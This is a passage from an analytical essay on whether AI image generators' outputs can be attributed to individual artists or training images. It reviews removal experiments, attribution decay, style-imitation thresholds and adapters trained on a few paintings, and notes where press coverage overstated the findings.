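If large generators work similarly, they could reuse the harbour painter's grey light and ochre band in a scene she never painted, because brushwork and colour can fit inside a patch. Small patches cannot carry composition and perspective, which depend on the whole picture. This is an inference, since the experiments used digits, clothes, faces and small photographs and did not measure style.

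Patch reuse would also make it harder to judge whether a picture depends on a particular artwork. In the theory, every pixel of a finished picture has an identifiable source patch. But if a hundred other painters made almost the same patch of grey sky, a near-identical patch would replace the source if it were removed. This is the preemption problem again, with one painting as the actual source and many others as backups.

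### What copies prove about style

A near-copy that reproduces a work's distinctive details proves that the work's content can be recovered from the model. It doesn't identify which file the model learned from, since the same picture may have come from a poster or postcard. It also doesn't show that the model can apply the painter's style to a new subject.

Recognisable content is weaker evidence than a copied image. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under set conditions. The generator still produced a recognisable Spider-Man when prompted with the character's name. A freely licensed photograph can show a person in costume, so a model may learn a character without training on any of the owner's own images.

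Failing to find copies is less conclusive than finding them. The search may have used the wrong prompts, and even a complete search would not rule out imitation of a style. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion to generate named paintings by about 20 classical and contemporary artists. Some outputs closely reproduced the painting, while others had little of its content but still showed the artist's style.

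*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports an audit of AI-generated art that found no credible copies. The audit flagged an image only if its similarity to a training picture exceeded 99% of the closest similarities among human works in the same style. It flagged none of the Stable Diffusion images and 0.28% of those from a second model, and the flagged images showed different subjects from the paintings they matched. This is reasonable evidence against copying, but the threshold allows for the resemblance normal within a style, so a new harbour scene in a painter's exact manner could easily go unflagged.

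## Removing works or artists and regenerating the image

Most outputs are not copies, so searching for copies can't show whether an output depends on a particular artist. Retraining the model without that artist's works can show this, but testing all 744 artists in a collection would take 745 training runs, one on the full collection and one for each artist removed.

Dai and Gifford reduced the computation needed by building generators with parts that they could switch off. They found that the more images a generator had trained on, the less its pictures changed when they removed any single image, person or artist. They call this attribution decay.

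### A generator with removable parts

Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensemble goes back to *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023). Many of the technical details below come from *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 study.

An ensemble consists of several separate diffusion models, or components, that train on different parts of the collection. The researchers give each unit a codeword, which is a row of ones and zeros with one position per component. A one means that the component trains on that unit. With four components and two ones in each codeword, there are six possible codewords, enough for six painters:

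| Painter | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At each step of making a picture, every component estimates the noise, and the program uses the average of the estimates. To remove painter A, the researchers switch off components 1 and 2 and average the estimates from components 3 and 4. They regenerate the picture with the same starting noise and the same prompt, if there was one. Components 3 and 4 never trained on A's work, but between them they trained on the work of all five other painters.

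The method works because every codeword has the same number of ones. Removing A would also remove another painter only if every component trained on that painter had also trained on A. Because their codewords have equally many ones, they would then have to be identical, and the researchers never use a codeword twice. If F's codeword were 1000 instead, switching off A's components would also remove F.

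A few components are enough because the number of codewords grows very quickly as components are added. Twelve components with six ones per codeword give 12! / (6! × 6!) = 924 codewords, enough to cover 744 artists, while eleven components give at most 462. By the same calculation, 33 components could give each of a billion images its own codeword.

Dai and Gifford used more components than the minimum. In the 2024 version, they used 24 for the collection by 744 artists and 22 for most others, and they trained each component on about half of the data. Removing one artist therefore switches off about half of the ensemble. The extra components presumably help the remaining half keep making good pictures.

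The ensemble saves training time, but the program still has to regenerate a picture once per unit. For one picture, this took from a few minutes with 256 units to a few days with 50,000.

An ensemble is also an unusual kind of generator, so Dai and Gifford trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data for comparison. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for how closely generated pictures match real ones. The two designs' scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did relatively better with more data, and their pictures were blurrier when there was little data.

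### How far one removal can move a picture

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford looked for the removal that changed it most. They call the size of that change the counterfactual radius:

R(y) = maxᵤ d(y, y₋ᵤ)

Here y is the original picture, y₋ᵤ is the version generated without unit u, and d is the distance between them. If removing three painters one at a time changed a picture by 2, 3 and 11, its radius would be 11. A small radius means no single removal made much difference.

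Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on parts of seven public image collections, with between 256 and 162,770 training images each. The collections included handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs, celebrity faces and art. For each ensemble, they averaged the radius over 25 to 100 generated images.

The average radius fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training images multiplies the expected radius by the same fraction. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for semantic distance, where 1 is a perfect fit. The decay is therefore clear on both measures, but semantic distance depends more on other factors, such as the kind of pictures in the collection.

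The evidence from measures other than pixel distance was weaker in 2024. Dai and Gifford tried four such measures with 23 ensembles, and the downward trend was not statistically significant at the 5% level for two of them. The 2026 paper reports decay on all four of its measures, including pixel distance.

The radius describes only the most influential unit, so the researchers also looked at removals with smaller effects. The median change and the 25th and 75th percentiles also fell with more training data, but the trend was weaker for the lower percentiles. One possible reason is that most removals change the image little even in a small collection, so more data mainly reduces the effect of the few that change it substantially.

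Dai and Gifford also tested several other explanations for the decay:

| Possible concern | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off components causes the decay | Train ordinary models from scratch, each without one image | 256 and 1,024 digits |
| Generators that follow text prompts behave differently | Train ensembles that take prompts | 712 to 162,770 celebrity photographs |
| Generators that follow category labels behave differently | Train ensembles that take a label from 0 to 9 | 256 to 8,192 digits |
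| One unit is a smaller share of a larger collection | Always divide the collection into 96 units | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Images in small collections get more repetitions in training | Repeat every image the same number of times | 10,627 and 162,770 celebrity photographs |

The radius fell significantly in every test, for both pixel and semantic distance. This makes it unlikely that attribution decay is a side effect of one choice in the experiment.

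The retraining test is the most important check on the method. It took 1,282 models, two trained on full collections and 1,280 trained with one image missing. Retraining showed the same trend as switching off components, but the test did not confirm that the two give the same answer, as Melcher writes in Kaptur. The test also covered only a fourfold increase in the number of images, all of them small pictures of digits.

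Dai and Gifford compared the two methods more closely in 2024, using collections of 384 digit and clothing images. For each generated picture, they listed the eight training images whose removal changed it most and the eight that looked most like it. In one set of 1,024 pictures, the two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures when they switched off components and for 283 when they retrained. Chance would give about 159. The two methods therefore agree with visual resemblance about equally often, but this doesn't show that they identify the same images as influential.

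In the test with 96 units, removals had less effect in larger collections even though each one took away the same share of the images, about 3 of 256 in the smallest collection and about 85 of 8,192 in the largest. When single images are removed, the share also shrinks as the collection grows, and that alone might explain a smaller effect. But Dai and Gifford assigned the digits to units at random, whereas a painter's works resemble one another. Other people's pictures can probably replace 85 random digits more easily than 85 paintings in one unusual style.

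### Pictures that did not change at all

A radius of exactly zero is almost impossible with ordinary pixel values, because tiny differences between models always change the image slightly. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white. Of 3,731 images it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) stayed identical no matter which unit they removed.

This proves that completely unattributable pictures can exist, at least for single removals. It gives little indication of how common they are, and the experiment made them easier to find than the main experiments would have. According to the 2024 version, this ensemble had 20 components and 190 units, and each component trained on only about a tenth of the data. Those numbers match codewords with two ones, since there are 190 ways to choose two components from 20. Each removal would then have switched off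 only two of the 20 components, instead of about half. The units were also random groups of about 316 digits.

For ordinary images, researchers have to decide how small the radius must be before an image counts as unattributable. Dai and Gifford suggested in 2024 that this threshold should depend on the context. Their main results show that attributability declines, but without an agreed threshold, they don't show what percentage of images are unattributable.

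### When the closest match is the wrong one

People often try to trace a generated picture by finding the most similar training image. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the unit that contained the closest match, regenerating the picture, and searching again with the removed images still included. If the new picture's closest match was again in the removed unit, they counted the original attribution as false, because the resemblance did not depend on training with that unit.

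The closest match can also change for unrelated reasons, such as small differences between the models. To correct for this, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen unit in place of the matching one. The false attribution rate is:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is the share of matches that survive the removal of the matching unit, and p₂ is the share that survive the removal of a random one. Suppose 54 of 100 matches survive when researchers remove the matching unit, and 90 of 100 survive when they remove a random unit. The rate is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6, so about 60% of the attributions were false. If both shares were 0.90, the rate would be 1, because removing the supposed source would matter no more than removing a random unit. The calculation assumes that unrelated changes are about equally likely whether an attribution is true or false.

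The false attribution rate was generally higher for ensembles trained on more data. The clearest evidence comes from two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on pictures of digits and the other on pictures of clothing. With 1,024 pictures from each ensemble, the rate rose almost steadily as the training collections grew, but at different speeds for digits and clothing. Because the speed depends partly on the kind of picture, results for digits can't give a precise rate for paintings.

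In Kaptur, a "false" match is only one where the picture did not need the matched unit. Melcher therefore goes too far in concluding that, with tens of thousands of training images, the nearest visual match is almost never the actual cause. In the earlier example of painters A, B and C with a shared style, an output might still look most like A's work after A is removed. The test would then count the match to A as false without identifying another painter as the real source.

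The method also always returns a closest match, however weak the resemblance. A high false attribution rate is a good reason not to rely on automatic nearest-match searches, but a much weaker reason to doubt a match when the generated image shares many unusual details with one work, as a near-copy does.

### What the experiments show about artists

In 16 of the 24 ensembles, the unit was a single image. In six it was all the photographs of one person, and in only two was it everything by one artist. The two art collections differ in much more than size:

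| | MetFaces | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Faces from artworks | Artworks of many kinds |
| Training images | 1,336 | 50,000 |
| Artists | 744 | 2,108 |
| Average images per artist | 1.8 | 23.7 |

The numbers of artists come from the 2024 version. The radius was much smaller for ArtBench than for MetFaces, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But either the larger number of images or the different kind of art could explain it. The MetFaces ensemble also made noticeably blurrier pictures than the ordinary model trained on the same data. The evidence about people is stronger because it comes from comparing larger and smaller parts of the same collection.

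The 2026 paper's two examples of removing an artist illustrate the trend well, but they are limited to two pictures and two very different artists. The picture that changed without Robert Campin's works came from the MetFaces ensemble, and its closest match was *Man in Prayer*. The picture that barely changed without Thomas Jones's works came from the ArtBench ensemble, and its closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo*.

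The study's best-known illustration, a generated portrait beside its near-identical alternatives, also comes from a model trained on MetFaces, the smaller of the two collections, with 744 artists. So some pictures from a small collection may barely depend on any one artist, while others, such as the one that changed without Campin, clearly do. One cannot tell from an average radius whether a particular output depends on a single artist.

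The experiments also did not test prompts that name an artist. The ensembles that took text prompts had trained on photographs of celebrities. An artist's name may be linked only to that artist's works, so without the harbour painter's 200 canvases, a model may have no way to learn which style her name refers to, even if it trained on thousands of similar harbour pictures. Attribution decay in images generated without a prompt therefore gives little reason to expect it when a prompt asks for a named artist's style.

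Dai and Gifford generated at most 100 pictures per ensemble for the main results. A sample that small would probably not include an artist's unusual style if it appears in only one output in 10,000, but a user could ask for that style on purpose. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they studied models' overall behaviour and that a model trained on a vast collection can still produce an attributable picture, citing near-copies of training images as an example.

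The largest art collection had 50,000 images, while commercial models may train on about a billion, 20,000 times as many. Dai and Gifford argue that attributing an output to a single unit is practically impossible for such models, because attributability is already much lower with tens of thousands of images. The trend makes that plausible for typical outputs, but nobody has measured the radius at that scale, and a power law that fits up to 162,770 images may not hold for a billion.

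### What remains after a removal

Removing an artist's works from the training data leaves in place the works other people made in response. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if developers removed all of Hockney's works. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said it could if the training data still contained traces of the painting. Parodies, derivative pictures and glimpses of the original in other images might be enough.

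The harbour painter's imitators could have the same effect. If they learned the ochre band from her, an unchanged output would show that the model did not need her files, but her work might still have influenced the output through theirs. A study would have to decide who counts as an imitator and remove their works too.

The removals may also be incomplete. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford took the art ensembles' compression network from Stable Diffusion and noted that its training data might overlap with their own. Switching off components leaves that network unchanged, so any influence an artist had on it remains. Gifford told MIT that the method deletes "all influences of the inputs", which is true of the components but may not be true of the whole system.

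The gap is probably small, since the compression network handles general visual detail and the components determine the image's content. To guard against it, Dai and Gifford also trained their own compression network on separate photographs for some of the celebrity ensembles. The 2024 paper doesn't describe a similar check for art.

A more serious concern is that averaging may itself weaken the influence of individual works. An ordinary generator uses a single network trained on every work, whereas only about half of an ensemble's components have trained on the harbour painter's canvases, and the program averages their estimates with those of the rest. If only her works contain the ochre band, averaging may fade it even before anyone removes a work. The blurry pictures from small collections suggest that averaging can blur details that differ between components.

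*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes a related design to limit how much any one copyrighted work can affect the output. It trains two models on separate parts of a collection and combines them. However, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this formal limit and still let users obtain verbatim copies, for instance by combining the results of many prompts.

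However, averaging can't easily explain the decay. The main ensembles in the 2024 version all had 22 or 24 components, so the amount of averaging hardly changed as the collections grew. The radius also fell in the retrained models, which had no averaging. So averaging may make the effects of single works look smaller than they would be in an ordinary model without causing them to shrink as collections grow.

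The ensembles can also bias the radius in the opposite direction, making it larger, because removing one unit changes the balance among the others. In the table of six painters, each painter's work is in two of the four components. When the researchers remove A, F's work is in both of the remaining components and B's is in only one, so F's share of the ensemble doubles relative to B's, although the removal was meant to affect only A. With more components the imbalance is usually milder, but it may still cause part of any change in the picture. A very small radius is therefore more convincing than it first appears.

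### Why single removals matter less

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay comes from redundancy, because other images in a large collection can make up for a missing one. This is the same overdetermination as with painters A, B and C, but on a much larger scale. When data is scarce, an image may be the only source of some feature, and removing it then changes the output.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* found that networks trained on entirely different photographs come to make nearly the same pictures, which independently supports this idea. If the components of an ensemble agree in the same way, switching off any half of them will change little. However, the experiment replaced the whole training set rather than one unit, and it used ordinary networks without averaging. It also did not measure where the shared information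 was, so it does not prove the conjecture.

Redundancy also suggests that works with features found nowhere else in the training data should be exceptions. A model can easily learn how light falls on water without the harbour painter, because thousands of others have painted it. But if nobody else paints an ochre band along the quay, adding unrelated images would not provide a substitute. The total number of images may therefore matter less than the number that resemble the artist's work, but Dai and Gifford did not vary these separately.

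Dai and Gifford suggest that removing duplicates, which developers do to reduce copying, may make outputs easier to attribute, because fewer images would remain to replace a missing one. They have not tested this, and one might expect the opposite, that less copying would weaken the links to individual works. Zhang and colleagues' finding that near-duplicates lowered the counterfactual memorisation of news articles is consistent with Dai and Gifford's suggestion, though the finding concerns text.

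For artists, the effect of deleting duplicates would depend on where the duplicates are. If the harbour painter's 200 files include ten copies of one canvas, removing her as a unit takes out all ten, so it makes little difference whether a developer had already deleted nine. If the other nine are on a poster seller's website, they belong to a different unit, and the model can still learn the canvas from them after her files are removed. Deleting those nine would make the output depend more on her own file.

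Dai and Gifford expect similar decay in other kinds of models, because redundancy is a property of the data. MIT describes the question as still open for large language models.

### Removing one unit and removing many

All these results concern leave-one-out tests, so they do not settle whether an output can be attributed to larger groups. Dai and Gifford use this difference to explain why other researchers keep publishing attribution methods that seem to work, although attribution to single units fails. Most of those researchers test their methods by removing many supposedly influential images at once, which can change the output even if no single image matters.

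*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) compares ways of scoring contributors by how well the scores predict the results of training a model on only some contributors' data. On its scale, 100% means the scores predict the order of the results perfectly, and 0% means there is no relationship. In one set of tests, leave-one-out reached between −1% and 4%, while Shapley values reached between 24% and 53%. Contributors who seem irrelevant when removed one at a time can therefore matter in combination, which a leave-one-out ranking may miss almost entirely.

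In a small experiment in the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford treated each of the ten digits, and each of ten types of clothing, as a single unit. When they removed every image of a type, either by switching off components of the generator or by retraining it, the generator usually produced that type less often. Each unit was a large group of images that others could not easily replace. Removing an art movement might have a similar effect, but they did not test that or combinations of artists.

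Dai made the same point to Yavuz more plainly, saying that if someone removed every artwork from the data, the model would not exist.

The study also suggests that a developer could limit how much published pictures depend on any one unit by calculating each generated picture's radius and publishing only those below a chosen limit. This would require a generator made of removable parts, and Gifford told MIT that companies would have to revise their models to use the method. An exact check would also require regenerating every candidate picture once for each unit. A picture that passed could still depend on several similar artists together.

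### Where press reports went too far

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reports that tracing a picture to a particular work or artist is impossible and that outputs are "completely" unattributable. The 2026 paper's title uses "often" instead, and in an experiment with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 pictures were completely unchanged. Gizmodo also reports that removing a work can leave the output the same even if the output looks exactly like that work. But near-copies are the most likely exception to attribution decay, a caveat that Dai and Gifford mention.

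A Spanish headline from Europa Press, *Un hallazgo del MIT revela que ninguna obra o autor influye* (2026), says that no work or author influences an AI image on its own. This is contradicted by the Robert Campin example, in which removing his works changed the picture significantly. Some of the overstatement may come from the researchers' own comments. Dai told Yavuz that with large data sets no piece of data significantly alters the image, leaving out the paper's qualifier "often".

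Other reports turn the finding into a claim about style. For example, Semafor says that if developers removed all of Picasso's work, the output might still resemble Picasso's. MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?* summarises a Fast Company article as saying that models can replicate an artist's style even when trained without that artist's work. Melcher notes in Kaptur that another popular example, involving the *Mona Lisa*, does not appear in the paper either.

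The claim about style may be true for artists with many imitators, but Dai and Gifford measured how much a picture changed after a removal, not whether it was in the removed artist's style. The closest evidence is the landscape that stayed the same without Thomas Jones, but it is linked to Jones only because one of his paintings was the nearest match in pixels. Testing the claim would require naming an artist in the prompt, with and without that artist's works in the training data, and scoring how much of the style remains.

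## Changing how much of an artist the model has seen

In the missing test, researchers would name an artist in the prompt and vary how many of the artist's works the model had trained on. This is expensive because they would have to train a separate model for each number of works. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Many Images Does It Take?* that it would cost about $10 million for an artist with 100,000 images. Two cheaper designs approximate this test. Researchers can train a model on almost no art and then add a few paintings, or they can take a finished model and compare artists who had different numbers of works in its training data.

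### A model trained only on photographs

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2025), in *Opt-In Art*, asked whether an image generator must have seen a lot of art before it can learn a painter's style from a few examples. They started with SA-1B, a large public collection of photographs, and captions written by another AI model. Because some of the photographs show art by accident, such as a tapestry on a wall, they first removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". Then they used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each image with 30 art terms, and removed the images that scored high. The caption filter removed 4.7% of the images and the CLIP filter 16.7%, which left 9.11 million.

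They also avoided reusing components that had already been trained on art. Their model follows the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which takes its text encoder from CLIP. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions together, so it may already associate a painter's name with a visual style. They replaced CLIP's encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. They also trained their own compression network, whereas Dai and Gifford's art ensembles used the one from Stable Diffusion.

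To teach the model a style, they froze its parameters and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They did this separately for 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings each (22 on average) from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. They picked paintings that were consistent in colour, brushwork and content. Each painting had a caption describing its subject, to which they could add a tag, "in the style of V* art", where V* stands for a meaningless new word. The adapter's training minimises the following error:

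error = ‖ε̂ₐ(x, c + tag) − ε‖² + 50 × ‖ε̂ₐ(x, c) − ε̂₀(x, c)‖²

Here x is a painting with noise ε added, c is its caption, ε̂ₐ is the noise estimate with the adapter and ε̂₀ is the estimate without it. The first term trains the model to restore the painting when the tag is present. The second term penalises any change in the model's behaviour when the tag is absent, which ties the style to the tag. Without the second term, the average style score in one test fell from 0.29 to 0.14. The score comes from a style descriptor, which gives images in similar styles similar numbers.

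### How good the imitations were

For the user study, Ren and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw three works by an artist and chose which of two other pictures matched the style better. After excluding workers who answered in under five seconds or failed a test question, the researchers had 2,242 answers from 42 people. In one task, each method had to redraw a photograph in the artist's style:

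| Competing method | Share preferring the photograph-only model with its adapter |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, given the artist's name | 65.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an adapter | 52.6% |
| StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.8% |
| StyleAligned on the photograph-only model | 67.0% |

The comparison between the two adapters is the most informative, because both models learned from examples but only one had trained on large amounts of art. The result was close to even, which suggests that earlier exposure to art gave Stable Diffusion little advantage once it had an adapter. However, the adapters were in different parts of the two networks.

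Earlier training on art seemed to matter more for StyleAligned, which takes the style from a single reference picture without any further training and so relies on what the model can already do. On Stable Diffusion it won almost two-thirds of the comparisons, which Ren and colleagues describe as a slightly higher preference. When they generated new pictures from text, StyleAligned's average style score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. Training on art is therefore useful to a model, although a few paintings and some extra training can largely make up for its absence.

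In the same text-to-image task, 76.2% preferred the adapted photograph-only model to Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. The adapted model also had a higher style score, 0.34 compared with 0.22, though its pictures matched the prompts slightly less well. The style scores are biased toward the adapted model because they measure resemblance to the same hand-picked paintings the adapter learned from, while Stable Diffusion was prompted with a name that may cover a whole career.

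The adapter could apply a style to new subjects. The published pictures include a green car outside a bakery in the style of Hokusai, who died in 1849. The painter Alan Kenny, who let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works, said that people who knew his art would recognise the results: "They would spot it, and I spot it." He also found the compositions weak. This is one artist's opinion, but it fits the idea that networks transfer colour and brushwork more easily than composition.

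### Could art have remained in the photographs?

Some art remained after filtering. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 random images from the filtered collection and found 71 that contained art, compared with 315 in a sample from before filtering. The 71 included 38 sculptures, 12 logos, 12 installations and 3 drawings, but no paintings. At that rate, the full filtered collection would have about 65,000 images containing art.

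A sample of 10,000 images contained no paintings, but the full set of 9.11 million could still contain some. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 2,700 paintings. That is far fewer than the more than 191 million images containing art that Ren and colleagues estimate were in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. It is more accurate to say that the model was trained on almost no paintings than on none.

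They also tested whether the model already knew Van Gogh's style. They kept the network fixed and adjusted only the numbers that represent a new word in the prompt, searching for values that would produce his style. The search worked with Stable Diffusion and failed with the photograph-only model. They conclude that the photograph-only model has no prior knowledge of art. That is too strong, because they tested only one painter and the search may have failed because it was poor. The result is still good evidence that Van Gogh's style came from the paintings used to train the adapter.

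Ren and colleagues acknowledge that photographs are not a fully neutral starting point. Photographers choose light, framing and composition, and many have learned from painters. A model could learn the harbour painter's low grey light from photographs of real harbours at dawn, and perhaps her cropped boats from photographers who crop similarly. It would be much less likely to learn her band of ochre along the quay from photographs.

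### What the attribution test credited

Ren and colleagues also used an existing attribution method to find the training images that contributed most to some outputs. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all Picasso paintings from the adapter's examples. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were photographs. In a picture of a guitarist in Kenny's style, the researchers traced the stage and musicians to photographs, and the colours, smooth edges and geometric shapes to Kenny's paintings.

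This division of labour is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. The method estimates influence from similarity, which Ren and colleagues say is only an approximation. They did not retrain the model without the credited photographs. The method also gives one score for the whole image, so a photograph could rank highly because it shows a similar house, even if it contributed nothing to the style. The top photographs for the Matisse picture therefore don't show that the model learned Matisse's style from photographs.

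### How many images before a model can imitate an artist?

Verma and colleagues studied models trained on art in the ordinary way. They define the imitation threshold as how many images of an artist's work, or of a person's face, a model must train on before it can produce recognisable imitations. They compared many artists within the same model instead of training many models with different amounts of one artist's work. They used 400 classical artists, 400 modern artists, 400 celebrities and 400 politicians.

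For each artist, they searched the training captions for the name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. Across artists and people, only about 60% of the images found this way contained the right subject, so they used CLIP to discard images that were not art and a style descriptor to discard works that did not resemble the artist's paintings on WikiArt. The second filter was about 95% accurate in tests, but it could not separate the work of the Japanese printmakers Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi. For artists with more than 100,000 matching captions, they used the share of downloaded images that passed both filters to estimate how many would pass in total.

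They then generated 1,000 pictures per artist from five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the name. The imitation score is the average similarity between these pictures and the ten training images closest to them. Finally, they put the artists in order of image count and used a change-detection algorithm, which looks for places where the average of a sequence shifts. The first shift is the threshold:

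| Model | Training collection | Classical artists | Modern artists | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 416 | 412 | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B (English) | 304 | 208 | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B (English) | 302 | 212 | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 330 | 292 | 617 | 385 |

The margins of error in the table's source, 1 to 5 images, make the thresholds look more precise than they are. Verma and colleagues recalculated each threshold 1,000 times with random subsets of the artists or people, and the margins cover only the uncertainty in the average result. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, individual results typically varied by about 56 images for classical artists and 26 for modern ones. With 200 paintings in the training data, the harbour painter would be too close to the modern threshold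 of 208 for anyone to say which side she is on.

The threshold for classical artists also changed between versions of the study. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) gave 112 images for Stable Diffusion 1.1. The 2025 version gives 304, though its appendix still says 112. The use of random subsets may explain part of the difference, but the gap is large enough that the threshold can't be stated much more precisely than "a few hundred images."

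An art expert rated generated pictures for 20 artists, half of them above the threshold, and the ratings agreed with the threshold 95% of the time. This supports the general finding that models imitate frequently seen artists better. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because the 2024 and 2025 versions report the same 95% agreement even though the thresholds had changed.

### Does the number of images cause the imitation?

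Comparing different artists can't by itself show what would happen if one artist's image count changed. Verma and colleagues made three assumptions to infer this from the comparison and tested each one.

The first is that artists are interchangeable apart from their image counts, so an artist with 300 images shows how any other artist would fare with 300. To check this, they compared artists whose counts differed by fewer than 10 images and found an average difference in score of −0.009 for classical artists and −0.001 for modern ones. However, positive and negative differences cancel out in this average, so it could be close to zero even if two artists with the same number of images often had very different scores.

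They also assume that nothing else explains the link between image count and imitation. Fame is an obvious candidate. A famous painter has more images online and also more followers who paint in a similar way, and a model could learn the style from both. To test this assumption, they took ten politicians who had become well known too recently for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to have trained on them. They trained the model further on between 50 and 800 photographs of each, mixed with random images to make 10,000 in total:

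| Photographs of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

At 250 photographs, the score reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. That threshold was 234 photographs, and Verma and colleagues take the closeness of the two counts as confirmation of it.

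This is the study's best causal evidence, because the researchers themselves varied the number of images. It shows that more photographs of a person lead to better imitation of that person's face. But the score rises gradually, with a larger increase between 50 and 100 photographs than between 200 and 250, so there is no sign of a sharp threshold. The conditions were also very different from the original training, since 250 photographs made up 2.5% of the images in this experiment but would be about one in 9 million in a collection of 2.3 billion. The experiment used only faces, and the art thresholds have no equivalent test. Fame and imitators are a bigger problem for those thresholds, because painters share styles much more than people share faces.

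The third assumption is that every image of an artist or person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues trained the model on 20 random selections of 400 photographs for each of five politicians, and the scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.03. But random selections of 400 will usually contain a similar mixture of useful and useless photographs, so this doesn't show that individual photographs are equally useful. Their results for the television personality Cacee Cobb suggest that they aren't. The training data had 706 images of her, well above the threshold, but only six showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly.

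Counting errors can also make it seem that a model needs very few images to imitate an artist. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had a high imitation score but only 19 images captioned with his full name. Another 15,850 images had captions with just "Mossa".

### General skill and the particulars of a style

Ren and colleagues trained their model on almost no paintings, a much larger removal than taking out one artist or even one movement. The model could still learn to render new scenes in a painter's style from about 22 examples. Much of what this takes, such as knowing what a boat looks like and how light, colour and edges relate, must therefore be available from photographs, which is strong evidence for general capability.

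The experiment is also evidence that a model has to learn the particulars of a style from examples. Without the adapter, the same model could not produce Van Gogh's style, even when the researchers searched for a prompt that would do it. The missing information came from a small set of his paintings. In an ordinary model it might also come from his imitators, whose works neither study removed, so the experiment doesn't show that the artist's own works are always necessary.

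The two studies seem to conflict on how many images are needed, since Ren and colleagues used at most 50 paintings and the thresholds for artists are all above 200. The difference probably comes from how the models were trained. An adapter trains only on one artist's carefully chosen works. With 1,000 training steps of five images each, it processes each of 22 paintings about 230 times. In ordinary training, the same paintings would be scattered among billions of other images, with captions of varying quality. Verma and colleagues say their thresholds apply only to ordinary training.

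The thresholds are therefore a poor guarantee of safety for artists. Verma and colleagues write that a model can't reproduce an artist or person who falls below the threshold, but they also say that their method can't determine the threshold for any particular artist. Someone who wants to imitate the harbour painter could also train an adapter on 20 of her canvases. Ren and colleagues similarly say of their own method that if a few pictures are enough, keeping art out of the original training data may not protect a style.

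### A body of work and a single picture

A threshold of 300 images doesn't mean that the 300th picture teaches the model the style. Suppose, unrealistically, that a model can't imitate the harbour painter at all with 199 of her paintings and imitates her perfectly with 200. If the collection has exactly 200, removing any one of them destroys the imitation, so each has the largest possible leave-one-out influence. Adding one more painting reduces the influence of every painting to zero, because removing any one of the 201 still leaves enough for a perfect imitation.

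When the score rises gradually with the number of pictures, each picture has little effect. In the experiment with politicians, going from 200 to 250 photographs raised the score by 0.05, or about 0.001 per photograph, which is far less than the variation of 0.02 to 0.03 between different sets of 400 photographs. Together, though, the photographs raised the score from 0.07 to above 0.3.

Attribution can therefore decay even when a model depends strongly on an artist. That an artist is above a threshold is evidence about their whole body of work, but it gives no reason to single out one painting as the source of a particular output.

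## Estimating influence without retraining

A company that wanted to credit artists for each picture it sells could not retrain its model every time. Researchers have therefore developed attribution methods, which use the finished model to give every training image an attribution score for a particular output. These scores estimate counterfactual influence, and researchers check them by retraining models in a limited number of cases.

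### Influence functions

Statisticians have long used influence functions to estimate how much a result depends on one data point, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Instead of removing a training image, one imagines giving it slightly more weight in training. The model's parameters would shift a little, and that shift would change how the model handles the generated picture. The method estimates the change from the finished model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, write the score of a training image xₙ for a generated picture x in this form:

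score(xₙ) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xₙ)

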